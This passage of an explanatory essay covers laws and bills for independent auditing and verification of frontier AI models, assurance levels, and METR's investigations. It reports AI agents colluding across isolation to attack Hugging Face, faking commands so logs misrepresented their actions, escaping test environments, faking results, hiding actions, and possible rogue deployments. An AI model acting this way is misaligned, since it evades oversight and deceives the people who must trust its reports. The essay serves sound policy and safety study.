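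Test results also need to agree across laboratories. Kaye's office accepted hoverboard certificates from any accredited body, which made sense because two competent laboratories that overcharge the same battery should get similar results. Two teams that test the same AI model may get different results, because its answers vary with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next, and a more skilful team may find an ability that the other missed. Better methods should narrow this gap, unless models also become better at recognising tests.

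Finally, the person who buys an electrical product is usually the person it might hurt. Weil argues that UL can therefore take manufacturers' money and still test strictly, because customers want a mark they can trust. Fires can also spread to neighbours' homes, but fire insurers covered those too, so the insurance industry wanted safe wiring in every building. Much of the harm from a frontier model, however, would fall on people who never chose to use it. Companies that insure hospitals against cyberattacks have a similar interest in safety today, but far less influence over which products succeed than the early fire insurers had.

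Better testing won't reduce this difference, which will last until the law changes who pays for the harm or makes testing compulsory, as Congress did for toys. For toys, though, Congress could set a numerical standard for laboratories to test against.

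## How do the laws and bills on private verification work?

Unlike lead in toys, a model's hacking skill has no agreed limit, and one that experts chose today might be out of date before the law took effect. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed regulatory markets as a way round this problem. The government would set an outcome, such as an acceptable risk of catastrophe, and license private regulators that compete to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them, and the government could withdraw the licence of a regulator that did poor work.

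King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed this approach for AI in April 2023. One private regulator might spend a month attacking each model's safeguards, while another might keep engineers inside the company to watch its experiments. Officials wouldn't have to know in advance which method was better.

Supporters expect private bodies to bring in expertise that governments lack. King suggests that former engineers from AI companies, veterans of the insurance industry and experts from government safety institutes would join these bodies. Supporters also expect private regulators to adapt faster, because they can change their tests when models change, while a legislature has to amend a statute. King adds that the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate if most of the danger comes to depend on how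 customers adapt it. A law that specifies an outcome could survive that change better than one that lists tests.

He also argues that competition would reward good work, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier. But a developer might prefer a lenient one, so the scheme relies on officials who can recognise bad work and are willing to revoke a verifier's licence.

No American law yet combines a government standard, licensed verifiers and a duty to hire one, though the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would. Illinois will require developers to buy audits but doesn't license the auditors, and California will designate verifiers without requiring anyone to hire them.

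### What passing can mean

Suppose again that Calder's published framework promises ten days of outside testing for any model that is good at hacking. A hospital then hears that Calder has "passed an independent assessment". This could mean that Calder kept its promise, that the promise was good enough, or that the new model is safe.

To check that Calder kept its promise, an auditor would read the contract with the outside testers, look at their logs and interview the managers who received the results. If the testers worked for ten days, Calder complied with its framework, even if they defeated the safeguards on the first morning, unless the framework commits the company to respond when that happens.

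Judging whether the framework is adequate takes more expertise than checking whether the developer complied with it. The assessor has to decide whether ten days is long enough, whether the testers had enough access, and what should happen if they succeed. King compares the two tasks to marking an essay, where a teacher can see at a glance that a student answered the question but has to work much harder to judge the argument. An assessor also needs some idea of how much danger is acceptable, which a compliance auditor doesn't need.

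Neither finding shows that the new model is safe. A tester would have to examine the model itself, with the safeguards it will have on release, to show that.

### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's AI safety law. Because that law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, much of the audit consists of checking whether the company did what it promised. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the promises are good enough.

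The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which compares the two states' approaches. This includes whether the company has named senior people to carry out its obligations and given them enough power to do so. An auditor could therefore report that Calder's head of safety lacks the power to delay a release.

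The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. It must list everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign the results. The developer must publish a high-level summary, while the Attorney General and the state emergency agency can see the report itself. A bad report carries no automatic penalty, but it would give the Attorney General much better evidence for a lawsuit than a published framework would.

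Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few such standards exist for frontier AI, though accountants have had them for decades. The first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as substantial compliance, so two of them might treat the same missed test differently.

### California's verifiers and auditors

A California Senate committee held back SB 813 in May 2025. Legislators revived the bill in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and in August the Assembly passed the final text 67 to 6, with no senator voting against it. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September.

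SB 813 changed substantially before its final version. In 2025, the bill would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. By June 2026, it would instead have created a seven-member state commission to write two levels of safety standard, a minimum and a more demanding one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in fields as different as medicine, finance and cybersecurity. The final text has no commission, no two-level standard and no protection from lawsuits.

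The remaining provisions set up a process for choosing verifiers. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. An applicant will have to disclose the benchmarks and methods it plans to use and show that it can assess an AI model's risks. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

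The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. Each verifier will report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and relevant changes to its funding. To help identify standards, the agency will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies.

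SB 813 sets criteria for verifiers but no level of safety that a model must reach. Two designated verifiers could use different methods and disagree about the same model without either breaking the law. The statute also explicitly lets developers build, release and operate models in California without hiring a verifier. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court may consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

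A developer might still pay for an assessment to reassure customers or to show a court, but it can't yet hire a designated verifier. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and the agency has another year to decide who qualifies.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. As CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows, from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without joining a public register. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Calder still wouldn't have to buy an audit of its compliance with SB 53, but anyone who sold it one would have to register.

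To register, an auditor gives the state its contact details, its certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedure. The state publishes these with a notice that it doesn't endorse the auditor, so registration doesn't prove competence. People can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond.

Registered auditors must also follow independence rules. They can't audit a system they helped to build, or assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the past 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted text only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Licensed accountants and their firms can follow their profession's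 rules instead.

The report on a covered audit must explain any failings, suggest remedies where appropriate and identify anything the auditor couldn't examine. Without this last requirement, a company could advertise a clean audit that left out its most dangerous model. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026), a news report on the signing, described the two laws as a system for evaluating whether models comply with state law. This description fits the audits under AB 1405 better than the verifiers under SB 813, who must be able to assess a model's risks. A Californian verifier could therefore reach a conclusion about a particular model, but only if a developer chose to hire it. An Illinois auditor doesn't have to reach such a conclusion.

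Other governments have committed to less. Virginia has ordered a study, and Connecticut has a pilot programme. A White House accord from September 2026 gives six companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors. The accord is not legally binding, though a company that missed the deadline might have to explain itself in public. If the companies meet the deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any.

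### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that the two had released in June to invite criticism.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts more duties on developers as their revenue and spending grow. Each group in this table must also meet the requirements of the groups above it.

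| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year |
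| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

King, who supports the bill, points out that the top level applies only to developers that pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A research company could spend well over $10 billion on a powerful model before selling anything, without needing a verifier. With revenue of $50 million or less, it wouldn't need a framework or a compliance audit either. King would apply the top level to any company that passes either threshold.

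He also objects that officials could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, the law would not cover it. King suggests that the law should also cover models that score high enough on official tests of dangerous abilities.

The bill's definitions are wider than California's in two relevant ways. It counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. It also counts help in developing or releasing a cyber weapon as a possible source of catastrophic risk, if that help isn't publicly available. If a criminal used Calder's model for such help, the model could therefore fall within the bill's definition even if he directed the attack himself, though it might not fall within California's.

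### The compliance audit

The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois but is narrower. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework, while an Illinois auditor checks compliance with the whole law, including the rules on what a developer must publish.

The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier safety but doesn't need a federal licence. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take away no notes. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

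A developer with a vague framework could pass this audit easily. The bill addresses part of the problem by creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The value of the compliance audit would depend heavily on those requirements. If a framework only had to address each topic, Calder could still pass by promising one meeting of managers.

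### The verifier's assessment

A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan that sets out its tests, measurements and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. In this regulatory market, the statute sets the goal and each verifier proposes its own way of checking that developers meet it.

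The goal is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and large each is.

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected cost of the disaster is $5 billion, so the benefits are greater and the precautions are acceptable. If the chance is 4 percent, the expected cost is $20 billion and the precautions aren't acceptable. With no record of past AI catastrophes, verifiers can't tell which figure is right, and two honest ones could easily reach opposite conclusions.

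The test also allows more danger from a more useful model. In the first case, a cheap safeguard might halve the risk, but the test wouldn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The test also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, so a large profit for Calder's customers could outweigh a danger to hospital patients who never used the model.

The best defence of this standard is that any decision to release a powerful model involves the same comparison. SB 1047 would have left that judgement to the developer at first. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outsider with access to the evidence would give a signed, written judgement.

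The assessment is continuous, with a report at least every six months, and it also covers models that the developer uses only internally. The verifier considers the developer's framework, management and risk monitoring, and what the developer has done about the risks it found. This goes well beyond checking compliance, but the verifier doesn't have to approve each model before release.

The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company can't ask for changes before officials see it. The next steps have fixed deadlines:

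- The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
- The verifier then has seven days to say whether those actions are enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must give the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If a federal or participating state official thinks the developer has removed too much, the Under Secretary must review the redactions. California has no such review for the documents SB 53 requires.

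A developer that refuses to hire a verifier or blocks its access could pay up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no penalty for a bad assessment. The Under Secretary's regulations could require some corrections, but otherwise the developer's main risk is that officials, investors and the public will read the verifier's opinion.

Verifiers could lose their licence if models they had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless they could show that they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. Victims would have little recourse against verifiers, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

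### The 72-hour referral and the emergency order

A verifier must also refer a case to the Secretary of Commerce if it decides that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. It must do so as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

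The first order is provisional and needs only a preliminary judgement. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request. At the hearing, the government must show that it has adequate evidence. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

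To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and reasons, and issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can challenge the order in a federal court in Washington, DC. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

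The Secretary can tailor the order, for example by letting hospitals and software makers use a model while barring everyone else. By default, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by renaming a slightly altered copy. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so others who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

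Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. This would protect developers from improvised orders by other agencies, but if the Secretary refused to act, nobody else in the federal government could restrict a model on that ground.

### Calder under the FRONTIER Act

Calder has revenue of $1 billion a year. Assuming steady sales, its revenue over three years is about $3 billion, below the $5 billion threshold. If it has spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time, it is a large frontier developer but not a very large one. It would need a compliance auditor but no verifier.

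Calder's model can write working attack code, and the company's security team doubts the safeguards. The auditor may not visit until months after the release. It would then check whether outside testers had spent the promised ten days on the model, and would probably find that they had, but nobody outside the company would have to consider whether ten days was enough.

Now suppose Calder earned $2 billion a year and spent $10 billion on AI over three years. It would need a licensed verifier, which could read the test results and question the security team. The bill gives a verifier access on request but doesn't expressly require a developer to report bad news to it. A verifier with engineers inside the company might learn of the attack code within hours, while one that visited twice a year might miss it.

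Suppose the verifier does hear of it, three weeks before the planned release, and concludes that its last favourable report is no longer valid. It has seven days to send a supplementary report to Calder and the Under Secretary. Calder then has seven days to describe its corrections, and the verifier has another seven to judge them. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the verifier gives its opinion on the day of the release. Calder's formal response to the Under Secretary isn't due until a week later, and nothing in this procedure stops Calder from releasing the model on schedule.

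The 72-hour referral could stop the release. The verifier would have to decide whether attack code for hospital and water systems, behind doubtful safeguards, poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The thresholds for deaths and damage are the same as in California's law. If the verifier decides the risk meets this standard, the Secretary could limit the model to vetted defenders while Calder strengthens the safeguards. If the verifier finds the safeguards inadequate but the catastrophe not imminent, Calder still decides whether to release the model.

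### The revised bill and the states

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the main targets. Congress could therefore have ended Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place.

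Supporters of this provision argued that national rules would spare developers from duplicate reports and contradictory demands. The June draft would have blocked state laws on model development in general. More than 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to King, and the July bill would override only a few kinds of safety rule. Encode, an AI policy group, called the July bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the narrower override and the strong auditing provisions but still wanted changes.

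Trahan has since revised the bill again. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the new version wouldn't override stronger state laws. Illinois could keep its audits, and other states could require more than Congress did. A developer might then have to satisfy several sets of rules, which the earlier override was meant to prevent.

Transformer also reported that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, though it would still let the government block a dangerous model. Two rival bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would give government officials a larger role in judging models. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

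### Who supports private verification, and who opposes it

Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, supports the FRONTIER Act because it sets one public standard and holds both developers and verifiers to it. Fathom also likes that the bill doesn't fix a single testing method in law. Verifiers could improve their methods as they competed, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed in practice. That power answers the objection that private verification means self-regulation, provided that the government can tell when a verifier's work has failed. A catastrophe would reveal the failure too late to be much use, and a year without a serious incident could be due to either good verification or luck.

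OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI's support fits its strategy of encouraging states to adopt compatible rules, and OpenAI has included outside audits in its blueprint for a federal law. Like SB 53, the Illinois law creates less new work for leading companies than for competitors that had published little.

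Anthropic has changed its position on timing. In 2024 it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought companies and governments should experiment first because nobody knew what standard to use. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were "clearly here". He compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, with the power to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

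Anthropic also published a proposal for how outside evaluators should work. An evaluator would examine the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report, then publish its own review. The review would cover whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer's risk estimate. The public would learn more than under the FRONTIER Act's procedure, in which the developer decides what to remove from the report before publishing it. Developers would also have to trust evaluators with some of their most valuable secrets.

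Trade associations have opposed several of these measures. TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed the June version of SB 813, arguing that AI is a global business. It pointed to a proposal for verifiers in Ohio and the pilot in Connecticut, and predicted that developers would face conflicting "best practices" that made compliance harder without making anyone safer. This objection applies much less to the enacted version of SB 813, because no developer has to use it and it directs the agency to avoid duplicating other audits where practicable. The objection is stronger against compulsory audits, especially if each state eventually writes its own requirements.

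TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other associations also objected to AB 1405. They wanted auditors to belong to a recognised profession, with certificates, duties of confidentiality and penalties for misconduct, and they called the current supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". AB 1405 as enacted partly meets these demands with a public register, independence rules and a complaints procedure. The shortage of auditors is harder to fix by law, but few people will start an auditing firm before there are customers, and Illinois has set a date by which there will be some.

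A more serious criticism comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's federal blueprint, including outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, though it allows some time to deal with it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and existing very large developers would have a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire one. By then a compliance auditor could do useful work with contracts, logs and interviews, but a verifier would also need tests that can measure catastrophic risk, because it would have to sign an opinion on whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk.

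## Can an outside tester establish that a frontier model is safe?

Testers can supply some of the evidence for a verifier's opinion, but they can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe.

Calder's security team needed only one piece of working attack code to prove that its model could write some, and a hundred earlier failures would not have changed that.

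If the team had found nothing, it would have learned less, because the model might have lacked the skill or the team might have worded its requests badly, allowed too little time or withheld a tool that a real attacker would use. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

One powerful method of elicitation is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a chosen task. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, the company ran fine-tuning experiments to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method and sent the company 17 recommendations. A tester who only sent questions to the original model would have learned little about this danger.

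Testing models doesn't get easier as they improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose Calder's safeguards have a fixed chance p of failing each time someone asks for attack code, and a tester makes n independent requests. The chance that the model refuses every one is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes an unbroken run of refusals very unlikely, so the usual convention is to rule out any p for which the run would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the largest p not ruled out, which is about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

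| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the tester can't rule out, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Even if a model refuses ten thousand harmful requests in a row during testing, as many as 3,000 could still succeed each year if users make ten million. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials. If each trial takes the model an hour, that is more than 340 years of running time, though many copies can run at once.

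The tester also needs a way to recognise failures. If the program that marks the answers misses half the failures, the tester needs twice as many trials to reach the same conclusion.

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on assurance, gives the example of a charity whose AI agent never leaks a donor's details in 10,000 tests. The charity can truthfully report that nobody saw a leak and that the agent passed. To claim that the agent won't leak anything in real use, the charity would also need evidence that real use resembles the tests. No number of tests can establish that the agent is incapable of leaking anything.

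Real use often differs from the tests. The same filter may block a thousand rewordings of one request, in which case those tests provide little more evidence than one. Attackers search for the rare request that works and then repeat it, so a failure that a tester would meet once in a million random tries could become routine.

A tester who examines one copy of a model at a time can also miss what many copies do together. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages and together did things that none could have done alone.

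### What each kind of access adds

A tester's conclusions depend heavily on what the developer lets it see.

| Access | What the tester can find out | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether a user can get dangerous help past today's safeguards | What the model could do without them, and what the company runs internally |
| The model without safeguards | How much harm it might do if the safeguards failed or someone stole it | How well the safeguards work |
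| Internal records | Whether the company ran the tests it describes, reported them fairly and obeyed its own rules | Anything that nobody recorded or the company held back |
| Staff | How managers really made a decision, and which records to ask for | Whether the account is true, unless the records support it |

For Calder, a tester with only the public product could try to get past the refusals. A tester with the unprotected model could measure the hacking skill directly. The records would show whether managers had seen the security team's doubts before approving the release, and an interview might reveal that an engineer had asked for another week.

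Even a tester with all four kinds of access can examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about one model but misleading about the company. A developer may have a well-behaved flagship product and a riskier research model that only its staff use. It may also guard its public service carefully but store the weights on a poorly protected server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without the safeguards the auditor checked. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions and how it uses its computing hardware.

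### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence to place in an audit. They range from the lowest level, where the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what the auditor can't check, to the highest, where the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion the auditor might reach | What it could miss | Rough cost |
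|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; test logs, unredacted safety documents, past incidents and interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
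| 3, high | Years; full access to every model, including its weights, with continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

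The costs are rough estimates. Calder could afford a second-level audit, since $1 million is 0.1% of its annual revenue, but a small research company might struggle to pay for one.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered the third very difficult at the time and the fourth infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make them possible during 2027. The fourth level borrows from arms control, where inspectors must satisfy a government that expects the other side to cheat.

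They also made recommendations about the auditors. Governments should create a body to inspect audits and discipline bad auditors, like the one that has overseen American company accountants since the Enron scandal. An accreditation programme would show which auditors are competent, and the law would protect people who test models in good faith. Public agencies could require audits of the AI they buy, and governments should settle which AI risks insurers may exclude. Auditors should choose their own methods, and developers shouldn't keep the test questions or train models on them without permission.

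Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test models or promote audits, so they have an interest in more testing and auditing. But they acknowledge that a limited audit can establish little. Most of the conclusions people want on a certificate, such as that there is no hidden, more dangerous model, require at least the third level of audit.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what deep access involves in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR. The investigators, including Greenblatt from Redwood Research, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI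 supplied.

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, for which it supplied transcripts that its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out in their drafts what these might leave out. OpenAI invited them back twice, and by the third visit it had added a much broader set of transcripts, covering agents that had used the main message board during the attack. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity.

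The investigators could therefore test whether the evidence was nearly complete instead of taking OpenAI's word for it. They substantially revised their report as the evidence improved. A tester who had stopped after two days would have known much less.

They still couldn't run the research prototype behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also couldn't search the company's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the main requirements METR had set out beforehand for a full investigation: investigators should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The work could take weeks or months.

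OpenAI's terms covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The terms did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could therefore describe one episode closely but not establish whether it was part of a wider pattern, which a certifier would most want to know.

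The records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent had faked commands, so the record showed one action while the agent performed another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would be harder to detect. An auditor who relies on a company's logs now has to ask whether the model could have altered them.

Most transcripts were also far too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it summarised a malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them but weren't confident they would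 have noticed.

This analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied free. That is roughly $300 per transcript. The transcripts were unusually long and complicated, and the credit also covered other analysis, but cost is still probably why nobody will examine three million trials this carefully.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. One wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, and a law requiring developers to submit to it after serious incidents.

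OpenAI set the dates and could redact anything that wasn't already public. It also supplied the computing credit. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators themselves warned this could weaken their work. Wijk and colleagues add that METR depends on good relations with developers. While drafting the report, they were aware that a hostile report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

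In OpenAI's defence, METR took no payment, and the company gave the investigators more time and data than it had promised. They stood by all their conclusions and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report noted it. The report was also unflattering. It described some 700 agents joining an attack that they recognised as outside their task.

The critics' strongest argument concerns the report's scope. The published findings seem credible, but the investigators had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or security, and they explicitly ruled out reading the report as a verdict on OpenAI's safety.

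### The four-developer pilot and longer visits

METR had already tried a broader approach. For a pilot assessment published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, including how their own staff used the models. The Decoder counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, and others faked results or hid what they had done.

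The main conclusion in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. The attack on Hugging Face two months later made this warning look well judged. But nobody could have turned the warning into a pass or a fail, because there is no agreement on how plausible a rogue deployment must be before a developer has to stop.

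Other METR reviews show how conclusions change with access. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document. Even a review of documents can expose a bad argument. METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier Anthropic report on automated AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. But a reviewer who sees only the company's argument can't discover facts that the company left out.

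Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access like an employee's. The team's first task was to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

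The public can't check how METR reached its conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A certificate that reported only the low risk would have omitted this possible crossing, which a regulator ought to know about.

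Deeper access can therefore leave the tester better informed but everyone else more dependent on the tester's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three OpenAI investigators, regards this as a serious problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Outside experts will find it hard to develop such a measure if they can't see the evidence.

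The opposing view is that testers learn by doing the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British research group GovAI, recommends that developers start hosting outside evaluators continuously now, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, one of which, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers their access well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

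Apollo's terms sensibly protect readers by barring it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### Models that behave differently in tests

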